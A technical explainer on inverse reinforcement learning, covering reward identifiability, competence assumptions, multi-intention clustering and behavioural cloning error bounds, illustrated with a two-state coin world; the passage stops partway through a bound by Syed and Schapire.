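# Recovering policies, value functions and successor features from several near-optimal demonstrators

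## What can be recovered from behaviour, and what must be assumed

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's reward from its behaviour. The reward is a number that scores each step the agent takes, and ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the inverse problem to earlier work in control theory and economics. In 1964 Kalman asked whether an observer could recover the coefficients of a cost function from an optimal controller, and in the 1970s economists tried to determine utility functions from observations.

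Learning from behaviour is useful in practice because people often find a task easier to do than to score. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, lane changes and distance from pedestrians. Although both were competent drivers, they did not believe they could confidently write down the weights. Recordings of driving, however, are easy to collect. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of vehicle manufacturers that learn from their customers' driving.

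Such recordings rarely come from one person with one aim. *PsiPhi-Learning* (Filos, Lyle and colleagues, 2021) describes a car surrounded by human drivers, each with their own destination and preferences. The car can log where each driver was, what each one did and which driver it was, but not anyone's reward. The drivers are the demonstrators and the car is the learner, which Filos and colleagues call the ego-agent.

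A learner can try to recover three things about each demonstrator: its policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state; its value function, which gives the reward it can expect from each state onwards; and its successor features, which are the totals of measurable things, such as metres driven or coins collected, that it will go on to accumulate. Estimating the policy alone requires very few assumptions. As Cao and colleagues note, the fraction of visits to a state on which the demonstrator took a given action converges on the true probability, so long as every state keeps coming up. Inferring the demonstrator's goal from its behaviour requires stronger assumptions. A driver who misses an exit either did not want the exit or made a mistake, and the recording is the same in both cases. To choose between these explanations, a learner has to assume something about the driver's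 competence.

### A world with two coins

The standard model of the setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. It also has a reward r(s,a) for each action in each state and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward t steps away count γ^t times as much as the same reward now. The learner starts with all of these except the reward.

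An example with two states, S and M, shows most of what can happen. At S, the action L picks up a red coin and ends the episode, while R leads to M and picks up nothing. At M, the action "on" picks up a green coin and ends the episode, while "back" returns to S and picks up nothing. No step is random, and the discount is 0.9.

Demonstrator A wants red coins and demonstrator B wants green ones. A takes L at S and goes back if an episode starts at M. B takes R at S and "on" at M. Some recorded episodes start at S and some at M, so the learner sees what each demonstrator does at both states.

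The value V(s) of a policy is the expected discounted total of future reward from state s. The action value Q(s,a) is the same total when the agent first takes action a and only then follows the policy:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and E stands for the expected value. Let a red coin be worth 1 to A and a green coin nothing. Then Q(S,L) = 1. From M, going back and then taking L is worth 0.9, and from S, walking to M and back first is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Going "on" from M is worth 0. So a wrong turn at S costs A 0.19, and a wrong turn at M costs 0.9.

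Features break the reward into parts. A feature vector φ(s,a) lists measured quantities for each state and action, and a preference vector w lists how much one agent cares about each of them, so that

r(s,a) = φ(s,a) · w.

Filos and colleagues call the features cumulants. In the coin world the features are (red, green). L has features (1,0), "on" has (0,1), and the two moves that pick up nothing have (0,0). A's preference vector is (1,0) and B's is (0,1). The features belong to the environment, which all demonstrators share, so only the preference vector w is specific to each demonstrator.

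Successor features, written ψ, are to features what Q is to reward: the expected discounted total of each feature after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. They obey the same recursion, with vectors in place of numbers:

ψ(s,a) = φ(s,a) + γ · E[ψ(s′,a′)], with a′ the policy's action in s′.

Because w is a constant, it comes out of the sum, and the action value is simply Q = ψ · w.

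L ends the episode, so A's successor features for taking L at S, ψ(S,L), are the feature vector of L, (1,0). "On" also ends it, so ψ(M,on) = (0,1). After "back", A is at S and takes L, which gives ψ(M,back) = 0.9 × (1,0) = (0.9,0). After R, A is at M and goes back, which gives ψ(S,R) = 0.9 × (0.9,0) = (0.81,0).

For B, the two actions that end the episode have the same entries. After taking R, B is at M and goes on, so ψ(S,R) = 0.9 × (0,1) = (0,0.9). After taking "back", B is at S and takes R again, so ψ(M,back) = 0.9 × (0,0.9) = (0,0.81).

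| State and action | Features φ | A's successor features | B's successor features |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, L | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| S, R | (0, 0) | (0.81, 0) | (0, 0.9) |
| M, on | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| M, back | (0, 0) | (0.9, 0) | (0, 0.81) |

A's entry for (M,on) is (0,1) even though A has no use for green coins, because successor features count what an agent would collect, regardless of its worth. The worth enters only through the dot product with w, and any w can be used, including another agent's. For example, the dot product of each entry in A's column with (0,1) gives the value of A's behaviour to an agent who wants green coins.

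The occupancy measure also describes a policy without reference to reward. It is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state-action pair. For episodes that start at S, A has an occupancy of 1 on (S,L) and 0 elsewhere, and B has 1 on (S,R) and 0.9 on (M,on). The expected return is the sum of each pair's occupancy times its reward. Using features instead of rewards in this sum gives the feature totals of the whole policy, which Abbeel and Ng call feature expectations. They are (1,0) for A and (0,0.9) for B.

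### The problem in its two classic forms

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted to do this both to acquire a skill by watching someone who has it and to find out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. They first treated the case in which the learner knows the entire policy, then the more realistic one in which it has only a finite set of trajectories. In all cases, the observed policy is optimal for a large set of rewards, a problem they called degeneracy. To choose among these rewards, they used a heuristic that prefers the one that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives.

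Abbeel and Ng changed the question four years later. Their learner is given the process without its reward, a list of features and the expert's feature expectations, and has to find a policy that earns nearly as much as the expert under the expert's unknown reward. The method also produces a reward along the way, but they are explicit that it may not be the true one. They also assumed less about the expert, who on their account is trying to maximise some weighted sum of the features "without necessarily succeeding". This assumption is more forgiving for imitation, but the method only guarantees a policy about as good as the expert's, even if the expert performs poorly.

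How much the degeneracy matters depends on the learner's purpose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a wrong reward is good enough for imitation if it produces the right behaviour, but not for learning the demonstrator's preferences. Cao and colleagues add that predicting what an agent will do after the environment changes requires the specific reward the agent faces, since another reward that fits the old behaviour may imply different behaviour in the new environment.

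### Why many rewards fit one behaviour

The crudest example is a reward of zero everywhere. Every action is then optimal, so every conceivable recording fits.

Rewards that do care about something leave plenty of room too. Take the coin world and suppose the learner knows that reward is a weighted sum of red and green. A's two choices, L at S and "back" at M, are optimal exactly when

w_red ≥ 0 and w_green ≤ 0.9 × w_red.

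The weights (1,0), (1,0.5) and (1,−3) all satisfy this, so A would behave identically whether it was indifferent to green coins, mildly fond of them or averse to them. B's choices imply the same constraints with the colours swapped, w_green ≥ 0 and w_red ≤ 0.9 × w_green. An agent with weights (1,1) fits neither pattern, because it takes whichever coin is closer, choosing L at S and "on" at M. Watching the demonstrators in both states therefore narrows each preference vector to a wedge.

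Within the wedge, optimal choices do not determine the scale of the weights. Multiplying a reward by any positive number never changes which policy is best, so weights of (10,0) produce the same optimal choices as (1,0).

Potential shaping is a subtler source of ambiguity. It assigns each state s any number h(s), called its potential, and adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that this never changes the optimal policy. They also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other addition to the reward may make a suboptimal policy look optimal.

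The proof is short, and Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, sets it out in full. Subtract h(s) from both sides of the recursion for the optimal Q and regroup the terms. The result is the recursion for the shaped reward, with Q(s,a) − h(s) as its solution. The subtracted amount is the same for every action in a state, so the ranking of actions does not move. Klassen points out that the identity holds for every policy and not only the best one, so shaping preserves near-optimal policies as well. A demonstrator who falls short by some amount under one reward falls short by exactly the same amount under all its shaped versions. (When episodes end, the end has to have potential zero. Otherwise the shaping terms leave behind a remainder that depends on how long the episode lasted.)

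If we start from A's true reward in the coin world and give M a potential of 2 and S a potential of 0, the reward for L stays at 1, the reward for R becomes 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the reward for both actions at M becomes −2. R followed by "back" and L is still worth 1.8 + 0.9 × (−2 + 0.9) = 0.81, so L remains the better choice, even though the new reward seems to describe an agent that likes walking to M and dislikes leaving it.

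The two rewards can lead to different behaviour when the environment changes. If M is walled off, R ends the episode immediately with no coin. A would still take L, but a learner that had settled on the shaped reward and stored it as a table of rewards for actions would take R for its 1.8 and get no coin. Skalse and Abate prove in general that, for the usual models of behaviour, the ambiguity is harmless as long as the learned reward is used in the environment it came from, but that its transfer to a new one cannot be guaranteed.

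Knowing the features in advance reduces the ambiguity in the reward. The shaped reward above gives R a reward of 1.8, which no weighting of red and green coins can produce, since R picks up neither. Restricting a learner to the two coin features therefore rules out shaping in this world. This assumes that we know what demonstrators care about, but the assumption can be slightly wrong. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward differs from the best weighted sum of features by a small residual, their learner's loss is at most proportional to the residual's largest value. A learner that has to infer the features from behaviour cannot rule out shaping this way. Filos and colleagues' inverse temporal difference learning (ITD) infers the shared features along with each demonstrator's successor features and preferences, and their theorem guarantees the features only up to potential shaping.

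### Three versions of the competence assumption

All of this assumes that the demonstrators always choose the best action. Researchers use three versions of this assumption, which support rather different inferences.

The strictest assumption is exact optimality, which means that in every state the demonstrator takes only actions with the highest achievable Q. Each observed choice then gives an inequality: the chosen action is at least as good as another. The rewards that satisfy all the inequalities form the feasible reward set, such as the wedge for A. The inequalities don't show how much better the chosen action is, so the learner cannot tell a margin of 0.19 from one of 0.9.

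Assuming exact optimality also lets a single mistake mislead the learner. If A once wanders from S to M and back before taking the red coin, the learner must conclude that L and R are equally good at S. But R only returns A to the same choice two steps later, at 0.81 of the value, so the two can be equal only if a red coin is worth nothing. This one detour rules out A's true preferences and leaves only those of an agent that is indifferent to red and does not like green.

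The second version allows a shortfall. The suboptimality gap is the best achievable return minus the demonstrator's return, under a given reward, and the assumption is that under the demonstrator's own reward this gap is at most some number ε. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, write it with occupancy measures:

SubOpt(r,d) = max r·d̃ − r·d ≤ ε,

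where d is the demonstrator's occupancy measure and the maximum runs over every occupancy measure d̃ that some policy could produce. A's detour costs 0.19, so with ε = 0.19 the true weights (1,0) stay in the feasible set. This version does not care where the losses come from. One expensive blunder, a string of small ones and a permanent bad habit are all acceptable if the total is small enough.

Allowing behaviour to be up to ε short of optimal enlarges the set of rewards that fit it. Suppose that a red coin is worth 1 and that A always takes L in episodes that start at S. Under exact optimality, a green coin can be worth at most 1/0.9, about 1.11, since otherwise A would have gone for it. With ε = 0.19, the ceiling rises to 1.19/0.9, about 1.32. The learner also needs ε and a fixed scale for rewards, which the recordings do not contain. Somebody has to declare ε for each demonstrator. The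 scale matters because a gap of 0.19 is serious when the best return is 1 but trivial when it is 1,000, and if rewards are small enough, any behaviour is within ε of optimal. Kim and colleagues fix the scale by requiring rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one over all states and actions. A reward that is equal for every state-action pair still meets these requirements, so they need further measures against it.

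The third version, soft-optimality, says how mistakes happen. The demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

π(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,a′)),

with the sum over all actions a′ and a number β that sets how sharply the choice favours the better action. Costly mistakes are then rarer than cheap ones. For A with β = 10, using the optimal values above, the wrong turn at S (cost 0.19) happens about 13% of the time and the wrong turn at M (cost 0.9) about once in 8,000. With β = 1 the figures are 45% and 29%, which is barely a preference.

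Authors differ on which Q goes into the formula. Skalse and Abate describe two common choices. Boltzmann rationality uses the Q of the optimal policy. Maximum causal entropy uses a Q that includes a bonus for acting randomly, which makes the formula the exact solution of a modified optimisation problem. Filos and colleagues instead use the value of the policy the demonstrator actually follows, written ψ·w with that demonstrator's own successor features. The three choices give slightly different numbers, but the logic is the same.

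Soft-optimality is a much stronger tool for a learner than the other two, because it replaces inequalities with equations. With β = 1,

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = log π(a|s) − log π(b|s),

so the ratio of two action frequencies measures how much better one action is than the other. The reward of zero no longer fits everything, since it predicts equal frequencies in every state. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes this point against the habit of citing constant rewards as proof that the problem is hopeless: under the maximum-entropy model they do not explain arbitrary behaviour.

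Some ambiguity survives, and Cao and colleagues determine exactly how much. Let λ be the weight on the bonus for randomness (it plays the role of 1/β). For a policy π that gives every action some probability, choose any function v of the state whatsoever. Then there is exactly one reward,

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(s′)],

for which π is the optimal soft policy and v its value function. The observed policy places no constraint on v. Two rewards built from two different choices of v differ by a shaping term, which means that potential shaping is the only freedom left. A count of unknowns agrees. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards, the policy supplies n(k−1) independent numbers, and n remain free. In the coin world that is four rewards, two observed frequencies and two free numbers. If the learner also knows that R and "back" pay nothing, it has the two missing facts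 and can solve for the weights. Where features are unknown, Cao and colleagues offer another way out: watch the same agent under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, and the reward follows up to a constant.

The equations are only as reliable as their error model. No finite reward makes the formula fit a demonstrator who never errs (A and B as defined above are the limit of ever larger β). Also, β multiplies Q, so an agent with weights (10,0) and β = 1 acts like one with weights (1,0) and β = 10. Filos and colleagues fix β at 1 and let the length of w account for differences in β, interpreting that length as how greedily the demonstrator pursues its goal. This combines strength of desire and skill in one number, and behaviour alone cannot separate them. They also describe their method as compatible with sub-optimal demonstrations, which is true for mistakes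 that become rarer as they lose more reward, but not for a fixed bad habit, which the learner will interpret as a preference.

In each version, the learner must also know how far ahead the demonstrator looks. Suppose an agent has weights (1,0.7) and a discount of 0.5. At M it goes on, because a green coin now is worth 0.7 and a red coin later is worth only 0.5. This choice is optimal under the agent's own discount, but a learner that assumes a discount of 0.9 concludes that green must be worth at least 0.9 of red, when it is worth 0.7. Skalse and Abate find that even slightly wrong discount factors or transition probabilities can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

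## Sorting the demonstrators: different goals or different skill

Each of these competence assumptions concerns a single demonstrator. A learner with recordings from several demonstrators must first decide which recordings reflect the same goal, because a recording constrains a reward only if the demonstrator was pursuing that reward. Two demonstrators may behave differently because they have different goals or because one is more skilled at pursuing the same goal.

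Suppose a learner in the coin world pools equal numbers of episodes from A and B, all starting at S, and treats them as the work of one agent. This agent takes L half the time and R half the time, and always goes on from M. If it is optimal, L and R must be equally good, so w_red = 0.9 × w_green. The weights (0.9, 1) describe an agent that values both coins and slightly prefers green, but A doesn't value green coins and B doesn't value red ones. If the learner adds episodes that start at M, the pooled agent appears indifferent there too, which requires w_green = 0.9 × w_red. Only weights of zero satisfy both equations.

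The opposite mistake is to treat a difference in goals as a difference in skill. Suppose the learner infers that A and B both have weights (1,1). Then A's only error is to go back from M for a red coin worth 0.9 when a green one worth 1 was available, and B makes the same error at S with the colors reversed. Neither loses more than 0.1 per episode, so a learner that allows a gap of 0.1 can describe both as near-optimal collectors of any coin.

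Assuming soft-optimality sometimes lets us distinguish different goals from different skill. Suppose a third demonstrator, D, takes L at S 60% of the time. The logarithm of the ratio of the two choice frequencies is 0.41, which must equal β times the difference in value between the routes. D's choices at S fit two descriptions equally well. D could be a careless agent who wants only red coins, with a value difference of 0.19 and β of about 2.1, or a careful agent with β = 10 and weights of about (1, 1.07), for whom the difference is only 0.04. D's choices at M can distinguish the two, because the careless agent would go back 87% of the time, while the careful agent would go on 84% of the time. This works only if D's errors follow the soft-optimal formula.

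### When the learner knows who acted

If each trajectory is labelled with its demonstrator, the learner can fit a separate reward to each demonstrator instead of sorting them first. Filos and colleagues do this by fitting a preference vector to each agent. Only the vector's direction shows the goal, so demonstrators with vectors (2,0) and (10,0) have the same goal.

If each demonstrator has a separate reward, a short recording gives the learner little data from which to infer it. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, give each demonstration its own reward and skill, but assume that all the rewards come from a common population whose distribution the learner must also infer. What it learns about the population from one demonstrator then helps it interpret the next. The rewards are non-negative and sum to one over all states, which fixes their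 scale, so a separate number c, equivalent to β, can represent skill.

The simplest version of their algorithm works by brute force:

1. Draw a population distribution at random, and from it a reward and a value of c for each demonstration.
2. Compute the soft-optimal policy for each reward and c, and the probability that this policy would produce the recorded actions.
3. Repeat many times, giving more weight to draws under which the whole set of recordings is probable.
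4. Take the weighted average of the rewards drawn for each demonstration as its estimate.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf call the soft-optimal formula "rather awkward and hard to justify", and offer a second model that doesn't use it. The learner assigns probabilities in advance to different suboptimality gaps, and this distribution replaces the fixed limit ε of the previous section. The learner then infers a range of plausible policies from each recording, computes how far each policy falls short of optimal under each candidate reward, and favours the rewards under which the shortfall is small.

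They tested the first model on randomly generated environments, using one 50-step recording per task from soft-optimal demonstrators with c between 2 and 8. With 20 tasks, even a model that assumed one shared reward found better policies than the demonstrators' own, and the multitask model did better still. As they added tasks, the multitask model improved while the shared-reward model slowly got worse, which they attribute to its assumption of a common reward. On a small chain of states, the second model consistently beat plain imitation when data were plentiful, whereas the first converged slowly. These problems were all small, and the demonstrators in the random environments followed the choice rule that the first model assumes.

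### When the recordings are anonymous

When the demonstrators' identities are unknown, the learner has to work out the groups and their rewards together. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) uses expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard procedure for fitting a model when some labels are missing. The learner chooses a number of clusters K and guesses a reward for each. It then computes how probable each trajectory would be under each reward and divides the trajectory among the clusters in proportion. It refits each cluster's reward by inverse reinforcement learning, weighting each trajectory by its share in that cluster. It repeats these last two steps until the shares settle.

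This example uses equal numbers of episodes from A and B at each starting state, with β = 1 and starting guesses of (1,0.5) and (0.5,1) for the two rewards. An episode in which A takes L at S has a probability of 0.55 under the first reward and 0.40 under the second, so the first cluster gets 58% of it. An episode in which A starts at M, goes back and then takes L contains two informative choices, and the first cluster gets 64%. These shares rise to 59% and 74% after one refit, and to 64% and 85% after two. B's episodes move towards the second cluster at the same rate. The starting guesses must differ, because with identical rewards every episode would stay split equally between the clusters.

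Babeş-Vroman and colleagues demonstrated the approach by learning a human driver's preferences in a simple highway simulator. A later study, described in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), used EM to sort students into subtypes from their behaviour, relying on 17 discrete features. According to that review, most methods for multiple intentions are also limited to discrete states.

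EM sorts demonstrators by goal only to the extent that its model of their skill is right. If the learner assumes β = 10 for everyone, a careless red-coin collector with β = 2.1 looks like a careful agent with weights (0.21,0), and may get a cluster to itself. Comparing the directions of the weights after clustering would still show that this cluster has the same goal as A's. The newer variants in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) and *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) let a demonstrator's intention change over time, but still assume that each step is soft-optimal under one of K rewards.

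K, the number of clusters, also has to be set in advance. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) removes this requirement with a Dirichlet process mixture, a prior that lets the number of clusters grow with the data. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) combines a related method with neural networks. All intentions share one network that computes reward features, and each new intention gets a small network of its own.

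Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the trouble comes from grouping trajectories by reward. When clustering and reward learning depend on each other, a failure in one spreads to the other, and it is hard to tell which failed first. Their method, CoMI-IRL, clusters the trajectories before learning any rewards. A transformer network turns each trajectory into a vector. During training, the network processes every trajectory twice with different random parts switched off, and learns to make the two resulting vectors similar to each other and different from those of other trajectories. It also learns to match short segments to the trajectories they came from. The method then links each trajectory to its nearest neighbours in a graph, splits the graph into communities, and runs ordinary single-reward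 inverse reinforcement learning on each community.

Mone and colleagues compared CoMI-IRL with Ess-InfoGAIL, a generative method that needs the number of behaviour modes in advance. They tested Ess-InfoGAIL with 3, 6 and 12 assumed modes, so that the assumed number was right in some cases and wrong in others. They report better clusters and rewards for CoMI-IRL, which does not need the number and can take in new behaviour without full retraining.

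Behaviour can differ even when the goal is the same. In the coin world, A's episodes from S and from M look quite different, though A wants a red coin in both. Mone and colleagues partly allow for this, since their modes cover both task and strategy, but they also assume that every trajectory is optimal for its mode. A clumsy demonstrator and a skilled one with the same goal could therefore end up in separate clusters with separate rewards. Mone and colleagues contrast their method with *Variational Trajectory Embeddings*, which turns trajectories into vectors to measure proficiency at a single task. Both methods therefore assume in advance whether demonstrators differ in goal or skill.

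### Demonstrators in different circumstances

Demonstrators can also behave differently because their environments differ. A robot with a weak motor moves differently from one with a strong motor even if both are heading for the same place. Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026), in *ConTraIRL*, train separate encoders for the dynamics and the goal. The dynamics encoder learns to give similar vectors to states from the same dynamics at the same stage of the task, whatever the goal. The goal encoder does the same for states with the same goal, whatever the dynamics. The learner can then build a reward for a combination of dynamics and goal that it has never seen together, using a few expert states from the new setting. Gui and colleagues report the highest returns among the methods they compared on four simulated control benchmarks, and better returns and success rates on simulated assistive robots.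 But ConTraIRL needs the environment to label the dynamics, the goal and the stage of the task, so it does not sort the demonstrations itself.

Once a learner knows that two demonstrators share a goal, differences in their circumstances can help it rule out rewards that fit one of them by accident. The shaped reward from the previous section gave 1 for L, 1.8 for R and −2 for either action at M, and it fitted A perfectly. A second red-coin collector, with a discount of 0.5, also takes L at S. Under the shaped reward, walking back and forth between S and M for ever would be worth about 1.07 to this agent, more than the 1 it gets for taking L, so the shaped reward is wrong. A red-coin collector in the world where M is walled off also rules it out, by taking L where the shaped reward favours R.

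Cao and colleagues turn this into a theorem for soft-optimal experts. One expert's policy leaves its value function v completely free. If two experts have the same reward, however, the formula for the reward has to give the same answer for both:

λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ · E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ · E₂[v₂(s′)].

Each state and action gives one such equation, so n states and k actions give nk equations for the 2n unknown values. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if two functions of the state, one for each environment, can produce identical shaping terms only when at least one of the functions is constant. If a common reward exists for such a pair, the policies determine it up to an added constant.

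That condition is awkward to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) restate it in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using a matrix with a row for each state-action pair and a column for each unknown value. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix's rank, its number of linearly independent columns, is 2n − 1. If the demonstrators differ only in their discounts, the actions also have to differ enough in where they lead.

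The coin world with discounts of 0.9 and 0.5 is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose two solutions existed, and let x₁ and x₂ be the amounts by which they differ in each expert's values. The equation for L forces x₁(S) = x₂(S), because L ends the episode and no later value enters. The equation for "on" likewise forces x₁(M) = x₂(M). The equation for R then requires 0.9 × x₁(M) = 0.5 × x₂(M), which is possible only if both are zero, and the equation for "back" does the same for S. There is just one solution. (Even the constant is fixed here, because episodes end and the value at the end is zero.)

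If both experts have a discount of 0.9, the equation for R becomes 0.9 × x₁(M) = 0.9 × x₂(M), which holds for any pair of equal numbers, so the shaping ambiguity returns in full. In Rolland and colleagues' matrix, the second expert's columns repeat the first's, so the rank cannot exceed n however many such experts the learner watches. A second expert who differs only in skill adds nothing either, since λ multiplies the log-frequencies and does not appear in the matrix. More recordings of the same kind of expert make the estimated frequencies more accurate and can fill in states that the first recordings missed. For A, adding episodes from M lowers the upper bound on a green coin's worth from 1.11 to 0.9. Kim and colleagues prove a related result for imperfect demonstrators who share a reward. A new demonstrator is certain to shrink the feasible reward set if it spends enough time, relative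 to its declared suboptimality gap, on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited.

Rolland and colleagues tested their condition on a 100-square grid where moves are sometimes random. One expert with a 40% chance of a random move and another with a 20% chance were enough to recover the reward up to a constant. So were experts with the same chance but different discounts. The condition fails if the state includes anything that evolves independently of the agent and of the other state variables, such as the weather or a market price, and then no number of experts can identify the reward. In a windy version of the grid, experts after the fourth added no information. The recovered reward was still wrong, but it was good enough to train an optimal policy under new wind patterns.

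Knowing the features also helps. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, two experts gave a rank of 552, well below the 799 required. When Rolland and colleagues restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known features, the corresponding rank condition held and they recovered the weights exactly.

These results assume exact policies, but recordings supply only estimates. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations may be badly conditioned, meaning small errors in the frequencies become large errors in the reward. In the coin world, solving for a value means dividing by the difference between the two discounts. This multiplies errors by 2.5 when the discounts are 0.9 and 0.5, and by 100 when they are 0.9 and 0.89.

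The theorems also assume that the experts share a reward, but the equations can have a solution even when the experts' rewards differ. The coin world has four equations and four unknowns, so a solution exists for any two policies that give every action a nonzero probability. A learner that wrongly paired a red-coin collector with a green-coin collector would get a precise reward that neither collector has. With a third action in each state, there would be six equations for the same four unknowns, and the equations for a mismatched pair would usually have no solution.

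## Recovering a policy: copying actions or matching feature totals

Once a learner knows which recordings belong together, a policy is the easiest thing to recover from them. The learner can copy the demonstrator's action in each state, or it can look for any policy that accumulates the same feature totals. Neither approach requires the demonstrator's reward.

### Copying actions

Behavioural cloning treats the recordings as a supervised learning problem, with the state as the input and the demonstrator's action as the correct answer. The learner picks a family of policies π_θ, usually a neural network with parameters θ that outputs a probability for each action, and adjusts θ to minimise the log loss

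L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(a|s),

where the sum runs over all recorded pairs of state and action. The loss is low when the policy gives high probability to the actions the demonstrator took. If there are few enough states for the policy to be a table, the best table contains the observed frequencies: if A took L on 87 of 100 visits to S, the clone takes L 87% of the time. A network does roughly the same, and also guesses what to do in new states from similar ones it has seen.

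With several demonstrators, the learner can train a separate policy for each, or a single policy π_θ(a|s,i) that takes the demonstrator's identity i as an extra input. A separate policy learns only from its own demonstrator's recordings. The single policy can learn how to stay in lane from every driver, and needs an individual driver's recordings only for what is specific to that driver, such as which exit to take.

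A policy cloned without the demonstrators' identities can behave in a way that no demonstrator does. Suppose the learner pools equal numbers of episodes from A and B at each starting state. Two thirds of the recorded choices at S are L, and two thirds of those at M are "on". A clone that learns these frequencies will begin one in nine of its episodes from S by walking to M and straight back, which neither A nor B does.

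The log loss does not involve reward, so the procedure is the same for good and bad demonstrators, and the clone copies their mistakes. A soft-optimal demonstrator takes its best action most often, so always choosing the clone's most probable action would remove that demonstrator's random mistakes, but it would not remove mistakes that a demonstrator makes consistently.

### How the clone's errors add up

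A cloned policy learns from the states its demonstrator visited, but when it acts, its own actions determine which states it visits. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that errors can therefore compound, and gives a bound on the loss that grows with the square of the episode's length.

The argument is short. Suppose that an episode has T steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state. The clone disagrees with the demonstrator in a fraction ε of the states the demonstrator visits. Until its first mistake, the clone follows the demonstrator's path, so the chance that its first mistake comes at step t is at most ε_t, its error rate on the states the demonstrator visits at that step. After the mistake it may be somewhere the recordings don't cover. In the worst case it pays the full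 cost at every remaining step, which is at most T in total. Adding up the steps gives

extra cost ≤ Σ ε_t · T = T²ε,

because the error rates ε_t average to ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the clone goes wrong in at most a tenth of episodes, but the expected extra cost can be as high as 10. Doubling the length of the episodes raises that limit to 40.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the bound is tight, since the extra cost does grow this way in some problems. They also give a condition that avoids this quadratic growth. Suppose the clone's error rate is ε on the states it visits itself, and one wrong action adds at most u to the cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Then the extra cost is at most uTε. When mistakes are easy to recover from, u is small and the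 extra cost grows only in proportion to T.

In the coin world, A loses only 0.19 if it takes a wrong turn at S, because it then comes back. A clone trained only on A's episodes from S has no examples of what to do at M. If it takes R by mistake and then guesses "on", it loses the red coin's full value. Recordings that start at M would teach it to come back.

Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger, collects this kind of data by running the clone and asking the demonstrator what they would have done in each state it reached. It then adds the answers to the data and retrains on everything. This requires a demonstrator who is available to answer questions, so it doesn't work for a car that has only a log of the surrounding traffic.

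The T²ε bound also treats ε as fixed, although ε depends on how much data the learner has. Counting whole episodes instead of single steps gives a more favourable result for cloning with the log loss. Suppose the learner chooses from a list of N deterministic policies, one of which is the demonstrator's. A policy that contradicts even one recorded action gave that action a probability of zero, so its log loss is infinite and the learner discards it. Now take a policy that would depart from the demonstrator's behaviour at some point in more than a fraction p of episodes. The chance that n recorded episodes all fail to expose it is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−pn). The chance that any such policy on the list survives is therefore at most N·e^(−pn). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for p shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

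loss ≤ R · log(N/δ) / n,

where returns lie between 0 and R. With a thousand candidate policies and a thousand recorded episodes, the learner can be 95% confident that its clone departs from the demonstrator in at most 1% of episodes, whether an episode lasts ten steps or ten thousand.

The two bounds are compatible because a longer episode tests each candidate policy at more steps, so the surviving policies have a smaller ε. If each step can lose up to 1 unit of reward, then R = T and the loss grows in proportion to T. The loss grows with T² again if the learner fits a separate policy for each time step, because log N then also grows with T. The episode-counting argument needs the demonstrator's policy to be on the list. For stochastic demonstrators, including soft-optimal ones, minimising the log loss still brings the clone's distribution over whole episodes close to the demonstrator's,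 but the general guarantee improves only with the square root of n.

Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, also allow the demonstrator to act at random, but their clone always takes a single action in each state at each time step. If it disagrees with the demonstrator's actions at a rate of at most ε at every step, its return over H steps is lower than the demonstrator's by at most

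2√ε · H² · R_max,

where R_max is the largest reward for a single step. The square root comes from dividing the states into two groups. Call a state good if the demonstrator takes the clone's action there with probability at least 1 − ε₁. The other states can then make up at most ε/ε₁ of the demonstrator's visits. The disagreements in good states cost at most ε₁H²R_max and those elsewhere at most (ε/ε₁)H²R_max. The total is smallest when ε₁ = √ε.

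Their second theorem shows that near-optimal demonstrators are easier to copy. If the demonstrator's suboptimality gap is Δ, the clone's shortfall is at most

4ε · H³ · R_max + Δ.

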